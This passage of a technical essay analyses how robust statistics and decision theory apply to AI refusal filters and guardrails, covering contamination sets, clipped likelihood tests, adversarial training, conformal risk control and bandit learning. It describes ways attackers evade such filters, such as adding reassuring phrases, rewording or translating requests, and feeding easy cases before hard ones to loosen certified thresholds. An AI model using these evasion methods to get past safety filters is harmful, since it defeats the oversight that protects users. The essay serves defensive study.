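where Q can be any distribution at all. Berger and Berliner (1986), in *Robust Bayes and Empirical Bayes Analysis with ε-Contaminated Priors*, studied how far posterior probabilities can range when the prior varies over a set like this. We can do the same for harm scores.

Suppose a request x makes up a share m of the reference traffic, and harmful requests worded as x make up a share h. The Q that raises the harm score most puts all its weight on harmful copies of x, which adds ε to both parts of the fraction:

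upper probability of harm given x = ((1 − ε)h + ε) / ((1 − ε)m + ε).

Let ε be 0.0001, or one request in 10,000. This hardly matters in the running example, where the upper probability for phrasing B is 0.55%, compared with a score of 0.50%, and is still below the threshold of 0.66%. But suppose a request appears once in a million and has a reference harm score of 0.1%. Then m is 0.000001, h is a thousandth of that, and the upper probability is 99%, because the unknown senders would outnumber the ordinary ones by 100 to 1 if they all used this wording. The lower probability is about 0.001%, so the operator learns almost nothing about how likely the request is to be harmful.

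Even with a reference harm score of zero and L = 150, the upper probability stays below the threshold only if the request makes up at least 1.5% of the traffic, and at most 66 wordings can be that common. Nearly all long prompts are rarer than that, so an operator who relied on this upper probability would refuse nearly all of them.

This is a more extreme form of the previous section's problem with updating first. Attackers who send 0.01% of the traffic can't be behind every rare request. If the operator plans in advance, the most the attackers can do is send harmful requests that the policy answers, which adds the same εL = 0.015 to the loss of every policy that answers anything. So, without randomising, the operator should either refuse everything or apply the ordinary threshold rule to the reference traffic. This seems sensible, but it does nothing to stop the attackers.

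To do better, the operator has to restrict Q. *Sets of Prior Probabilities and Bayesian Robustness* mentions requiring the contamination to be symmetric or single-peaked, but neither condition means much for text. An operator could instead assume that no wording is more than ten times as common in Q as in the reference traffic. The upper probability for the rare request then falls from 99% to 0.2%. But a trick that spreads through a forum may be common among attackers and absent from past traffic, so this assumption could easily be false.

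Grouping requests by topic has a similar effect. For a topic that makes up 10% of the traffic and has a harm score of 0.1%, the upper probability is again 0.2%. Attackers would then look for harmful requests that fall into the same group as harmless ones.

### Limiting the influence of one cue

In 1965, Peter Huber found a more useful remedy for decisions that combine several observations, some of which may be corrupt. Suppose a filter checks a request for five cues, which are independent once we know whether the request is harmful. Each cue has a *log-likelihood ratio*, the natural logarithm of how many times more common it is in harmful requests than in harmless ones. The filter adds these ratios and, when 1% of requests are harmful and L = 150, should refuse if the sum is above −0.42.

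Four of the cues have a log ratio of +1 and the fifth has −6. The sum is −2, which gives a harm score of 0.14%, so the filter answers. The fifth cue outweighs the other four because it is about 400 times as common in harmless requests as in harmful ones. If it is a phrase that students use when they ask about homework, an attacker can add it to a harmful request.

Huber's test clips each log-likelihood ratio before adding. With clips at ±1.5, the sum is 4 − 1.5 = 2.5, the harm score is 11%, and the filter refuses. The unclipped test is fragile because it amounts to multiplying likelihood ratios, and a single factor near zero or infinity can ruin the product, as *Huber-robust likelihood ratio tests for composite nulls and alternatives* (2024) points out.

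Huber proved that clipping the likelihood ratio is minimax when the clips have the right values. He put a contamination set around each hypothesis, here "harmless" and "harmful", and found the pair of distributions, one from each set, that is hardest to tell apart. This pair has the same role as the least favourable prior did earlier. Its likelihood ratio is the clipped ratio of the original pair. The data could come from this hardest pair whichever test is used, so no test has a better worst case than the clipped one.

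Vallinayagam, Pensia and Jog (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing*, give the equations for the clips. If a reassuring cue appears in a share a of harmless requests and a smaller share b of harmful ones, the filter should treat it as at most c times as common in harmless requests, where

a/c − b = ε/(1 − ε).

If a cue appears in 40% of harmless requests and 0.1% of harmful ones, an ε of 8% gives c ≈ 4.5, with a natural logarithm of about 1.5. The cue's rarity in past harmful requests is much weaker evidence that a request is harmless when some attackers might be faking the cue.

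Huber's contamination affects only a share ε of the observations, but an attacker writes the whole request. Against the clipped test, the attacker needs three such phrases instead of one, since 4 − 4.5 is below −0.42. The attacker can also add many mildly reassuring cues, each too weak to be clipped. Clipping therefore makes the attack take more work but doesn't prevent it.

Whether the attacker can plan the corruption matters less. Vallinayagam and colleagues compare an adversary who corrupts data blindly with one who sees the full dataset first. Up to a constant factor, a test needs no more observations against the informed adversary than against a blind one with a slightly larger ε. *Beyond least-favorable distribution pairs* (2026) describes work on tests that run over a stream of messages, in which the guarantees still hold when the contamination depends on earlier messages.

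The operator also has to choose ε. *A General Decision Theory for Huber's ε-Contamination Model* (2015) notes that nobody can estimate it from the data when the contaminating distribution could be anything. A rough guess isn't always good enough. Vallinayagam and colleagues constructed distributions on three outcomes for which a clipped test with a very slightly low ε does no better than ignoring the data, because its two error rates add up to nearly 1 as the data grow. A slightly high ε can greatly increase the number of observations needed. They chose these distributions to produce the effect, and a change in ε of the order of ε² does little harm. An operator who is unsure should probably guess high, since the test then only needs more data.

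### Capacities and reworded requests

In 1973, Huber and Volker Strassen extended the theory to many other sets of distributions. They used *capacities*. A capacity v gives each group of requests a number from 0 to 1, with 0 for the empty group and 1 for all requests together, and never gives a larger group a smaller number. It also has to satisfy some continuity conditions. Upper probabilities are the standard example. A capacity is *2-alternating* if, for any groups A and B,

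v(A ∪ B) + v(A ∩ B) ≤ v(A) + v(B).

For the contamination set, the upper probability of any non-empty group A is (1 − ε)P(A) + ε. If A and B don't overlap, the attackers' share ε appears twice on the right side of the inequality and once on the left, because the attackers could all be in A or all be in B, but not both.

Huber and Strassen proved that if both hypotheses have 2-alternating upper probabilities, a hardest pair exists and the likelihood-ratio test between its members is minimax. According to *Asymptotically Minimax Robust Hypothesis Testing* (2017), these are the largest classes known to have a minimax test of this form.

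Pydi and Jog (2022), in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk*, apply this to attackers who alter inputs. Think of each request as a point in space, and suppose an attacker can move it by a distance of at most δ. If A is the region where the filter answers, a harmful request gets an answer whenever it lies within δ of A. So the attackers' success rate is P₁(A^δ), where P₁ is the distribution of harmful requests before any rewording and A^δ is A with a margin of δ around it. If only harmful requests move, the worst expected loss in a system with 1% harmful traffic is

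0.99 × (share of harmless requests refused) + 0.01 × L × P₁(A^δ).

Suppose the requests lie on a line, with the harmless ones spread evenly from 0 to 6 and the harmful ones from 4 to 10. The filter refuses everything above a cutoff, and L = 150. With a cutoff of 4 and no attack, the loss is 0.33. If attackers can shift their requests down by 1, those that started between 4 and 5 get through and the loss rises to 0.58. Lowering the cutoff to 3 stops them all and reduces the loss to 0.495, but the filter then refuses half of the harmless requests.

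Pydi and Jog prove that P(A^δ), as a function of A, is a 2-alternating capacity in Euclidean space. Huber and Strassen's theory therefore covers attackers who reword requests as well as those who add new ones. Pydi and Jog use this theory to show that the game between classifier and attacker has an equilibrium in which neither side randomises.

No classifier can defend well against some attacks. *Adversarial Risk via Optimal Transport and Optimal Couplings* (Pydi and Jog, 2019) derives a lower limit on any classifier's error rate when an attacker can move each input by up to δ. Suppose each harmful input is paired with a harmless one so that as many pairs as possible have members within 2δ of each other. The attacker can move both members of such a pair to the same point, where no classifier can distinguish them. If the two classes are equally common, the lowest possible error rate is half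 the share of such pairs. For refusals the limit should be weaker, because harmless users don't alter their inputs to help the attacker, so the members of a pair have to be within δ of each other.

*A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (Frank, 2024) found that in many one-dimensional examples, the best boundary under attack lies within δ of the ordinary one, as the cutoffs of 4 and 3 do here. It also notes that two classifiers can agree on essentially all unattacked data and still have different error rates under attack. An operator who tests filters only on past traffic could therefore unknowingly pick the one that makes more errors under attack.

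### What adversarial training minimises

*Adversarial training* is the usual way to train a neural network to withstand altered inputs. For each training example, it looks for the change of size at most δ that most increases the network's loss. It then adjusts the network to reduce the average of these worst losses. As Rios Insua and colleagues describe, the search is approximate. It repeatedly changes the input in a direction that increases the loss, while keeping the total change within δ.

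This is also a minimax rule over a set of distributions. Pydi and Jog show that, under mild conditions on the loss, the average of the worst losses equals the worst average loss over all distributions reachable by moving each example at most δ. These distributions form a ball around the training data in the *∞-Wasserstein distance*, which measures the furthest that any example has to move. *Distributionally robust optimisation* trains a model to minimise its worst expected loss over a set of distributions, and adversarial training is a special case.

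We can work out the attacker's best change one example at a time because changing one example doesn't use up any of the allowance for another. The contamination set is different because attackers who send x can't also send something else.

The guarantee depends on the quality of the search and covers only changes within δ. Frank reports that even for those changes, a leading method reached 71% accuracy on a standard set of small images, compared with over 99% for ordinary training without an attacker. Rios Insua and colleagues cite calls to replace distance-based limits with more realistic models of attacks. In their example, a spammer just adds a word that is common in legitimate email.

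### Can a tiny change in the model reverse the conclusion?

Choosing ε or δ is part of robust Bayesian analysis, which Berger's *An Overview of Robust Bayesian Analysis* defines as the study of how sensitive Bayesian answers are to uncertain inputs. The analyst computes the answer for every prior and model in a plausible class, and trusts the result if the answers vary little. For a refusal filter, the natural check is whether the whole range of harm scores lies on one side of the threshold.

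*On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference* (Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan, 2013) proves a theorem which suggests that this check will often fail. The theorem measures how far apart two models are by their *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. The analysis starts with a typical model for continuous data and allows every model within some fixed distance of it, however small. If the measurements are precise enough, the posterior estimate of a quantity can then be anywhere in the range that the original prior allowed, no matter how much data there is.

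In their illustration, a statistician wants the mean of an unknown distribution on the interval from 0 to 1, and has one observation, close to 0.5. The original model has a parameter between 0 and 1 that moves the distribution from one end of the interval to the other, and its posterior estimate is 0.5. They then cut a gap around 0.5 in every distribution whose parameter is below 0.999, leaving almost no probability there. The gap is so narrow that the new model is nearly the same as the old one in total variation. But the observation is now almost impossible unless the parameter is at least 0.999, so the estimate jumps to nearly 1. A different set of gaps would bring it close to 0.

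Wallstrom and Higdon (2013), in *Is Bayesian inference "brittle"?*, object that these models depend on the observed data. They argue that nobody would know where to put the gap before seeing the data or believe in it afterwards. In their example, four observations between 0.15 and 0.40 give an estimate of 0.26. A model with gaps can move the estimate close to 1, but only by relying on parameter values such as 0.99, for which the chance of four observations that low is about 10⁻³⁸. They conclude that the set of models is too large.

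Evans reviewed a related paper by Owhadi and Scovel, *Brittleness of Bayesian inference and new Selberg formulas* (2013), for *Mathematical Reviews*. He adds that real measurements have limited accuracy, so the possible data are always finite, and he distrusts paradoxes that vanish in the finite case. Owhadi and colleagues agree that Bayesian methods are robust when the number of outcomes is finite. This is reassuring for a filter with two phrasings, as the move from 0.50% to 0.55% showed, but not very reassuring for long prompts, where nearly all of the finitely many outcomes have a probability far below ε.

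Owhadi and colleagues reply to the objection that the worst prior depends on the data by pointing out that this is true of any sensitivity analysis, so the objection would rule out the whole method. They regard brittleness as an extreme form of dilation. They also tried ruling out the gaps by requiring every model to give the observed data a probability within a factor α of some reference value. In one example, the largest possible prior estimate was 0.5. With α = 1 the data can't change that estimate, so it is robust but the statistician learns nothing. The largest posterior estimate is 0.8 for α = 2 and about 0.99 for α = 10. If the limit applies to each observation separately, even a factor of 1.1 gives 0.99 after 25 observations.

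Wasserman (2013) wrote in *Wasserman on Wasserman* that challenges of this kind to Bayesian inference remained unanswered. *Qualitative Robustness in Bayesian Inference* (2014) proves a related result about how the posterior behaves across possible datasets, and this result holds even when the model is correct. A forum commenter (*Comments on "When Bayesian Inference Shatters"?*) called the gaps cheating but could not say which measure of closeness would exclude them.

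For ordinary science, Wallstrom and Higdon seem right, because nothing in nature deliberately puts gaps exactly where the data will fall. An attacker, however, knows exactly what their request will be and can choose wording that the filter's model associates with harmless users. The upper probability of 99% for a rare request has the same structure as the brittleness examples, but here somebody could have a motive to make it true. Attackers are limited by their number, which an analysis of one request at a time leaves out.

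Owhadi and colleagues suggest that coarse models may be safer than sophisticated ones when information is limited. Grouping requests by topic is one way to use a coarse model, and it has the drawback described earlier.

### Which attacker does each distance describe?

Choosing a distance means assuming something about what attackers can do. In the table, the Wasserstein sets keep the shares of harmful and harmless requests fixed.

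| Set around the reference traffic | What attackers can do | What they can't do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Contamination, share ε | Send extra requests of any kind, up to a share ε of the total | Change or remove other people's requests |
| Total variation, distance ε | Replace up to a share ε of the traffic with anything | Affect more than that share |
| Kullback–Leibler divergence | Make some existing requests more common and others less so | Send anything with a reference probability of zero |
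| ∞-Wasserstein, distance δ | Reword every request a little | Reword any request by more than δ |
| 1-Wasserstein, distance δ | Reword a few requests completely | Exceed an average change of δ |

A total-variation attacker can do everything a contamination attacker can at the same ε, and more, but the difference is modest. Vallinayagam and colleagues show that a test against total-variation attackers needs at most a constant factor more observations than one against contamination with twice the ε.

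Choosing total variation instead of transport can reverse a decision. In the running example, moving all the attackers who use A to B changes 0.9% of the traffic. Suppose L = 60. An operator who assumes attackers can change their phrasing but not their 1% share of the traffic answers everything, for a loss of 0.6. An operator who allows any change within a total variation distance of 0.009 must allow for up to 1.9% of requests being harmful. The minimax policy is then to refuse each request with probability 60/61. Total variation is the better choice if attackers can flood the system with requests, but it is much too cautious if they can only reword the requests they already send.

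The Kullback–Leibler divergence is the average, under the new distribution, of the logarithm of the ratio between new and reference probabilities. It is infinite if the new distribution gives positive probability to anything that has probability zero under the reference. An operator whose model gives an unseen attack probability zero will therefore not defend against it, however large the set is. *Some comments about James Watson's and Chris Holmes' "Approximate Models and Robust Decisions"* (2016) raises a similar concern about posteriors. A neighbourhood of fixed size around a very concentrated posterior is tiny, which can give a false impression of robustness.

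When the reference probability is small but positive, the divergence gives little protection. Suppose attackers put 0.01% of the traffic on one harmful request. If the request's reference share is one in a billion, the divergence is about 0.001. If that share is a million times smaller, the divergence is only 2.3 times as large. An operator whose set includes the first attack needs to enlarge the set only a little to include the second, so rare requests cause much the same problem as they do with contamination.

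Transport distances seem to fit refusals best, because most attackers start with something they want to know and look for a wording that gets past the filter. But the operator needs a measure of distance between texts that reflects how much effort rewording takes. Translating a request into another language changes nearly every character but takes only a few seconds, so a limit on the number of changed characters would leave one of the easiest attacks out of the test. A distance based on meaning would include it, provided the system that measures meaning isn't vulnerable to the same rewordings as the filter.

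## Guarantees for abstaining on arbitrary inputs

The sets in the previous section all limited attackers in some way, such as by their share of the traffic or by how far they could reword a request. Some guarantees hold for any inputs an attacker chooses, provided that the system may *abstain*, or decline to judge an input. An operator would presumably refuse requests that the filter can't judge, so using these guarantees means accepting those refusals.

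### Looking at the inputs before judging them

*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) studies a classifier that learns from n correctly labelled inputs and then receives n new ones, any of which an attacker may have replaced. The paper assumes that the correct label depends only on the input, through a rule that belongs to a known class.

A classifier that has to label every request can't guarantee anything when the inputs are arbitrary. If all past requests were in English, for example, they may not show how to label requests in Welsh. Abstaining on unfamiliar requests deals with this problem, but it doesn't help when the classifier mislabels a request that looks familiar. An attacker who finds such a request can send it repeatedly, and the operator can't plan to abstain on it without knowing where the classifier makes mistakes.

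Looking at the new, unlabelled inputs first helps a filter decide where to abstain. Suppose requests lie on a line, the harmful ones fill one unknown interval, and all past requests were harmless. The interval then contains no past requests, so it must fit into one of the gaps between them. If the filter refuses everything in any gap that holds more than k new requests and answers the rest, it answers at most k harmful requests, wherever the interval is. A thousand copies of one request can therefore lead to refusal even if each copy looks normal.

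The algorithm that Goldwasser and colleagues propose, Rejectron, extends this idea to other classes of rules:

1. Train a classifier h on the past inputs.
2. Among the new inputs that h still labels, look for a rule in the class that disagrees with h on more than a share ε of all new inputs, yet agrees with h on every past input.
3. If such a rule exists, abstain wherever it disagrees with h, and return to step 2. Otherwise stop.

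This works because the true rule agrees with h on all past inputs, so it is always a candidate in step 2. If h mislabelled more than a share ε of the new inputs, the search would have found a candidate and the algorithm would have continued. The algorithm never abstains on past inputs, so it rarely abstains on ordinary new inputs, which resemble them.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the classifier mislabels at most a share ε of the new inputs and abstains on at most a share ε of the ordinary ones, where

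ε = √(2d log₂(2n)/n) + log₂(1/δ)/n.

Here d is the *VC dimension* of the class, the largest number of inputs that its rules can label in every possible way. The bound holds even if the attacker knows the past inputs, the classifier and the algorithm. It also means attackers can't make the filter refuse many ordinary users by flooding it with strange requests.

### What the bound is worth to an operator

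If L = 150 and only attackers alter their requests, the expected loss is at most 150ε for mislabelled requests plus ε for abstentions. This bound is below 0.99, the loss from refusing everything, only if ε is below 0.66%. For a class with VC dimension d = 10, such as weighted scores over nine features, the operator would need about 11 million labelled past requests and as many new ones to get ε that low. A language model used as a filter has a vastly larger VC dimension, which would make the bound uninformative.

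Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, for some classes, no algorithm can reduce the combined rate of errors and wrongful abstentions below order √(d/n). In ordinary learning without an attacker, the error is of order d/n. Cutting the rate to a tenth therefore takes about a hundred times the data against arbitrary inputs, compared with about ten times in ordinary learning.

The guarantee also requires the attacker to send all the new inputs before the classifier decides where to abstain. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that a detector of explicit images could run daily and block images retroactively, but a chatbot's operator can't take back an answer. The operator could instead use yesterday's traffic to decide where to abstain today, and a similar bound holds if today's requests come from the same distribution. Attackers who change their phrasing overnight break that condition, as they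 did in the retraining cycle.

Processing requests one at a time does not give the operator a guarantee either. Goldwasser and colleagues describe earlier work in which the learner receives arbitrary inputs in sequence, with immediate feedback on errors, and note that even intervals on a line are impossible to learn in this setting. A gap always remains between the nearest inputs known to lie inside and outside the interval. An attacker can pick the next input from that gap, so the learner must keep abstaining or risk a mistake.

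A more basic difficulty is that harmful and harmless users may send the same words. In the running example they share two phrasings, so no rule based on the phrasing is always right. Goldwasser and colleagues show that, in such cases, even if some rule in the class has an error rate of at most η both before and after the inputs change, no algorithm can guarantee a rate of errors and abstentions below order √η. In the example, calling every request harmless is wrong 1% of the time whatever the attackers do, so we can take η to be 1%. Then √η is 10%, ten times the share of harmful requests, and a guarantee of that size would be useless here.

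Even where the guarantee applies, refusals may fall unevenly across groups. Goldwasser and colleagues warn against the method when the training data under-represent some group, such as dark-skinned people in face recognition, because unbalanced rejections can themselves do harm. A refusal filter would be most likely to abstain on requests written in a dialect or language that is rare in past traffic.

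### A floor on refusals

An operator may instead set a target, such as at most 10% errors among the requests that the system answers. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, derives a minimum rate of abstention for any such target. Let μ be the error rate if the system answered everything, α the target, and p the share it answers. Errors on answered requests make up at most αp of the total. The other requests can account for at most 1 − p, even if every one of them would have been an error. So

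μ ≤ αp + (1 − p), which gives 1 − p ≥ (μ − α)/(1 − α).

In one of Kotte's tests, a language model with 72 billion parameters picked out names in news text with an error rate of 24%. To reduce that to the target of 10%, it has to abstain on at least 15.6% of inputs. It would get 240 of 1,000 inputs wrong, and abstaining on 156 of those would leave 84 errors in 844 answers, just under 10%. A smaller model with an error rate of 42% has to abstain on at least 35.6% for the same target.

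The floor is calculated as if the system abstained only on cases it would get wrong. Real systems rank cases by a confidence score, and a poor ranking means they must abstain more often. Of the six scores Kotte compared, the best general-purpose one was how often the model gives the same answer when asked repeatedly. On most datasets, it ranked a correct answer above a wrong one 60% to 82% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

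Attackers can make a score worthless. In the running example, 1% of requests are harmful. If the operator wants at most 0.5% of answered requests to be harmful, the floor on refusals is only 0.5% of requests. But attackers use whichever phrasing gets more answers, so under any policy based on phrasing, harmful requests get answers at least as often as harmless ones. At least 1% of answered requests are then harmful, and the operator can meet the target only by answering nothing.

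### Thresholds when the data change

*Conformal risk control* is a way to choose the score above which a system answers. The operator takes labelled examples, starts with the strictest threshold, and checks whether the error rate among answers is below α with high confidence. The operator keeps loosening the threshold until the check fails. This requires no model of the data, but future cases must come from the same distribution as the examples.

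One version of the check works like a series of bets that the error rate is below α. With α = 10% and the largest bet Kotte allows, each correct answer multiplies the stake by 1.05 and each error multiplies it by 0.55. If the true error rate is 10% or more, the stake doesn't grow on average, and the chance that a stake of 1 ever reaches 10 is at most 10%. So if the stake reaches 10, the threshold passes at 90% confidence. This takes 48 correct answers if there are no errors, and each error adds about 12 to the number needed.

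Kotte tried three such checks on 716 combinations of model, dataset, score and target. With targets of 20% or less, the checks certified between 51 and 80 combinations, and none of these exceeded the target on held-out data in the main run. Most of the others failed because the base error rate was above the target, often by a lot.

The guarantee failed when the data changed. Kotte set thresholds on one dataset, such as a collection of trivia questions, and used them on another, such as a set of real search questions. On 14 of 16 such transfers, the error rate among answers exceeded the 10% target. *Adaptive conformal inference*, which adjusts the threshold after each outcome, also failed on 14 of 16, at all seven adjustment speeds Kotte tried. The few runs that met the target abstained on almost every input.

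Adaptation helped with gentler changes. When Kotte split datasets in time order, fixed thresholds missed the target in 15 of 25 cases and adaptive thresholds missed it in one. In Kotte's formula as printed, errors *lower* the threshold, which would let more answers through. Kotte describes the opposite in the results, so the formula is probably a misprint, but the adaptive results deserve some caution.

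A monitor that learned the outcome of every case, answered or not, stayed within the target error rate on all 16 transfers. It runs a betting test for each threshold and answers only at thresholds that have passed. Like any system that meets the target, it had to abstain on at least a third of inputs on the easiest transfer and 82% on the hardest, because the base error rates ranged from 40% to 84%. Kotte's figure of 65% to 97% answered comes from easier data.

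In *Conformal Selective Acting*, Khosravi and Huo (2026) developed a closely related method for models that a hospital or law firm might run on its own data. A program checks each output, and the share of released outputs that fail the check must stay below a budget at all times, not just in the long run. Their system runs a betting test on each of 15 thresholds, uses the most permissive one that has passed, and releases nothing if none has. It never exceeded the budget in 480 runs across eight benchmarks. At the budgets they highlight, it released 29% to 72% of outputs.

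They then put the test questions in deliberately bad orders, in 16 settings with 10 runs each.

| Method | Settings where it exceeded the budget | Settings where it answered nothing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conformal Selective Acting | 0 | 9 |
| Conformal risk control | 4 | 9 |
| Adaptive conformal inference | 15 | 0 |
| Always answer | 16 | 0 |

The abstract describes Conformal Selective Acting as valid and "non-refusing" on every cell, but the method answered nothing in 9 of these 16 settings. Its average error rate of 3.2% counts those nine as zero. In the seven settings where it answered, the average was about 7.3%.

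Even these orderings are milder than what an attacker can do, because they only rearrange a fixed set of medical and mathematics questions, and an attacker can write new ones. Khosravi and Huo's bound also includes a term for how much error rates drift after a threshold has passed its test. Attackers could increase this drift by sending easy cases until the system certifies a threshold, then sending hard ones.

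Both studies measure whether the model did its task correctly, such as finding the right name or choosing the right diagnosis, but not whether people misused its answers. A correct answer can still be harmful, and no program can reliably check how someone used it.

### Learning only from answered requests

Kotte's monitor requires feedback on whether the answers it withheld would have been wrong, which operators rarely learn. Kotte proves that if feedback covers only answered requests and the data can change arbitrarily, no system that ever answers can guarantee that its error rate among answers stays within the target at all times.

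If two streams of requests differ only in whether the requests are harmful, then while the system refuses, it learns nothing that would distinguish them. If it ever starts to answer, it does so in both streams, and its first answer in the harmful stream is an error. Adjusting the threshold faster or slower does not change this.

A filter that starts refusing phrasing B because of an attack likewise gets no further evidence about B, so it can't tell when the attack has ended. Human reviewers could label a sample of refused requests, and Khosravi and Huo analyse a version of their method in which the checker examines only a fraction of cases. But reviewers see a request's words but not its purpose, so labelling works best when the words alone show whether an answer would be harmful.

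The operator could also learn by answering a few requests at random. In the running example, answering a random 1% and refusing the rest raises the expected loss only from 0.990 to 0.995. A million requests would then produce about 100 harmful answers, which the operator could use to estimate θ if the harm comes to light. But attackers have no reason to prefer either phrasing while the operator answers at random, so the estimate would go out of date as soon as the operator used it to answer one phrasing more than the other.

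The impossibility result concerns errors per *answer*. The loss in the running example counts harmful answers per *request*, which is easier to control because a refusal never adds to it. *Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk Via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2026) proves a guarantee of this kind for *conditional value-at-risk*, the average loss over some worst fraction of cases. If the system in the running example answers every harmful request, the average loss is 1.5 per request, but the average over the worst 1% is 150.

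The controller becomes more cautious when a running estimate of this tail loss is above the target, and less cautious when it is below. After T rounds, the tail loss exceeds the target by at most a constant times 1/√T, for any sequence of bounded losses, even if an opponent sees the controller's setting before each round. The updates use only losses that the system incurred, so feedback on answered inputs is enough. The method assumes that some setting is completely safe, which for a filter means refusing everything.

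This guarantee holds against an adaptive opponent, but it limits harm without limiting refusals. Suppose an operator allows harmful answers to at most 0.1% of all requests. If attackers make up 1% of the traffic and use whichever phrasing the system answers more often, they reach this limit once the system answers a tenth of requests in that phrasing. The system then has to refuse at least nine in ten harmless users. With L = 150, the expected loss is at least 1.041, which is worse than refusing everyone.

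### Learning the credal set

So far the operator has had to choose a credal set in advance. In *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, Kosoy (2024) asks whether a learner can discover the right set through repeated decisions. In an ordinary bandit problem, a learner repeatedly picks one of several options, called arms, each with a fixed but unknown distribution of rewards. In Kosoy's version, each arm x has an unknown credal set H(x) of distributions over outcomes. Whenever the learner picks x, an adversary chooses a distribution from H(x), and the learner sees an outcome drawn from it. The adversary's choice can depend on everything that has happened, including the learner's current choice of arm.

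The learner's benchmark is the best reward that someone who knew the credal sets could guarantee:

V* = max over x of the smallest expected reward over H(x).

Regret after T rounds is T times V*, minus the learner's expected total reward. The goal is for regret to grow more slowly than T, so that the average shortfall per round approaches zero.

Kosoy gives the example of a town where traffic lights control one road to the beach and another to the cinema. The expected number of leisure trips is constant but unknown, while the split between the two roads can change every day, for instance because drivers react to the lights. This closely resembles the refusal problem, with attackers as the drivers and phrasings as the roads. If the operator didn't know that 1% of requests are harmful, the unknown constant would be the share of harmful requests, and θ would be the split. With L = 150, the benchmark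 policy is to refuse everything if that share is above 0.66% and to answer everything otherwise, so the operator only has to learn the share and doesn't have to predict what attackers will do.

Kosoy's regret differs from the regret in the minimax-regret rule. If θ stays at 0.1, refusing everything loses slightly more than refusing only A. The minimax-regret rule counts this difference, but Kosoy's measure doesn't, because nobody could have *guaranteed* a loss below 0.99.

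The algorithm keeps a set of hypotheses that fit the observations and optimistically picks the one with the highest guaranteed reward. It repeats that hypothesis's best arm until the results let it narrow the set substantially. In the meantime, the learner either does well or gathers evidence that the hypothesis is wrong. Kosoy proves that regret is of order √T, up to logarithmic factors, when the credal sets are defined by linear equations on the expected outcome.

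"A share q of requests is harmful" is such an equation, but the operator's interval from the first section doesn't fit the theory because "θ is at most 0.40" is an inequality. Kosoy reports that regret bounds are often poor in simple problems where each hypothesis is an inequality on the expected reward and the learner sees only the reward.

The learner also needs enough information about each outcome to calculate its reward. An operator therefore has to find out whether refused requests were harmful, which is again a problem when only answered requests produce feedback.

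Kosoy's thesis doesn't show that the learner can do its calculations in a reasonable time. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) gives a polynomial-time algorithm for one linear class. In this class, arms and outcomes are points in two balls, the reward is a weighted sum of their coordinates, and each hypothesis is a set of linear equations linking the arm to the expected outcome. The algorithm's regret is also of order √T up to logarithmic factors. No learner can improve on the √T dependence, so halving the average shortfall takes about four times as many rounds.

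The learner keeps an ellipsoid of combinations of arm and average outcome that it treats as possible. It scores each arm by its worst outcome, with a penalty added for outcomes outside the ellipsoid so that unlikely ones count for less. It plays the arm with the best score until the average outcome falls too far outside the ellipsoid, then enlarges the ellipsoid to include that outcome and chooses again. At most about log T enlargements can happen, and each adds about √T to the regret. The remaining regret is about 1/√T per round, which also adds up to √T. An earlier version with fixed blocks of rounds had regret of order T^(2/3). OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra found the improvement from the authors' notes.

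Small changes make the problem NP-hard, so no polynomial-time algorithm can solve every case unless P = NP. This happens if the outcomes form a simplex (the set of all probability distributions over a list of categories) instead of a ball, if the arms form a general polytope, or if the equations become slightly more complicated. In all these cases, finding the best arm is hard even for someone who knows the credal sets, so the difficulty isn't only in learning. Kosoy and Pathak also construct a problem in which finding the best arm is easy but learning is still hard.

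A filter that sorts requests into categories has outcomes in a simplex, and its loss depends on the product of refusal rates and traffic shares. Either feature puts it outside the tractable class. Some of these filters are still tractable, and with two phrasings the calculation is short. An operator can also restrict the choice to a short list of complete policies, such as the four in the running example. Each policy is then an arm, and Kosoy and Pathak note that with finitely many arms the problem reduces to an ordinary adversarial bandit. The standard algorithm Exp3 handles that problem in polynomial time with regret of order √T.

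## Experiments in small decision problems

Few researchers have experimentally compared averaging over hypotheses with acting on the worst plausible one. Two studies did so using bandit problems small enough to calculate every probability exactly. In the first, the worst-case rule did no consistently better than averaging. In the second, the worst-case rule did far better than a Bayesian with a very bad prior and far worse than a Bayesian with a good one.

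### Acting on the most alarming plausible theory

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) studies a *guardrail*, a program that blocks an agent's proposed action if the estimated probability of harm is above a limit C. The guardrail has a list of theories about the world and updates their weights using everything it observes. Its estimate is the highest harm probability among the theories that are still plausible, rather than an average over the theories.

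Theories are ranked by posterior weight, heaviest first, and a theory counts as plausible if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of that theory and all those ranked above it. Setting α = 1 keeps only the top theory, and a lower α keeps more.

Suppose an operator in the running example gives 98% weight to θ = 0.1 and 2% to the theory that every attacker uses B. Averaging gives a request in B a harm score of 0.59%, just below the threshold of 0.66%, so the system answers. With α = 0.01, the guardrail keeps both theories, uses the second theory's score of 4.8%, and refuses. With α = 0.05, it drops the second theory and the score falls to 0.50%, so the guardrail is less cautious than averaging. Averaging starts to refuse requests in B when the second theory's weight passes 3.6%, a figure that depends on the losses assigned to the two errors, whereas the guardrail starts when that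 weight reaches α, regardless of those losses.

Bengio and colleagues prove that if

α < δ × (prior weight of the true theory),

then with probability at least 1 − δ, the guardrail's estimate is never below the true probability of harm, at any time and for any action.

The proof uses 1 divided by the true theory's posterior weight, which doesn't increase on average when the true theory generates the data. Like the stake in the betting tests of the previous section, it therefore has at most a 10% chance of ever rising tenfold. So, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's weight never falls below δ times its prior weight, and any theory with a weight of at least α stays on the list. The observations don't have to be independent, so the bound can hold while attackers change their behaviour, provided some theory with positive prior weight correctly describes those changes.

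That is a demanding condition. In a simple example from the paper, a coin is fair, but the only theories are that it favours heads or that it favours tails by the same amount. The posterior swings between the two theories forever, coming arbitrarily close to certainty in each. A filter whose theories leave out the attackers' trick could be in a similar position, and the highest harm probability among several wrong theories guarantees nothing.

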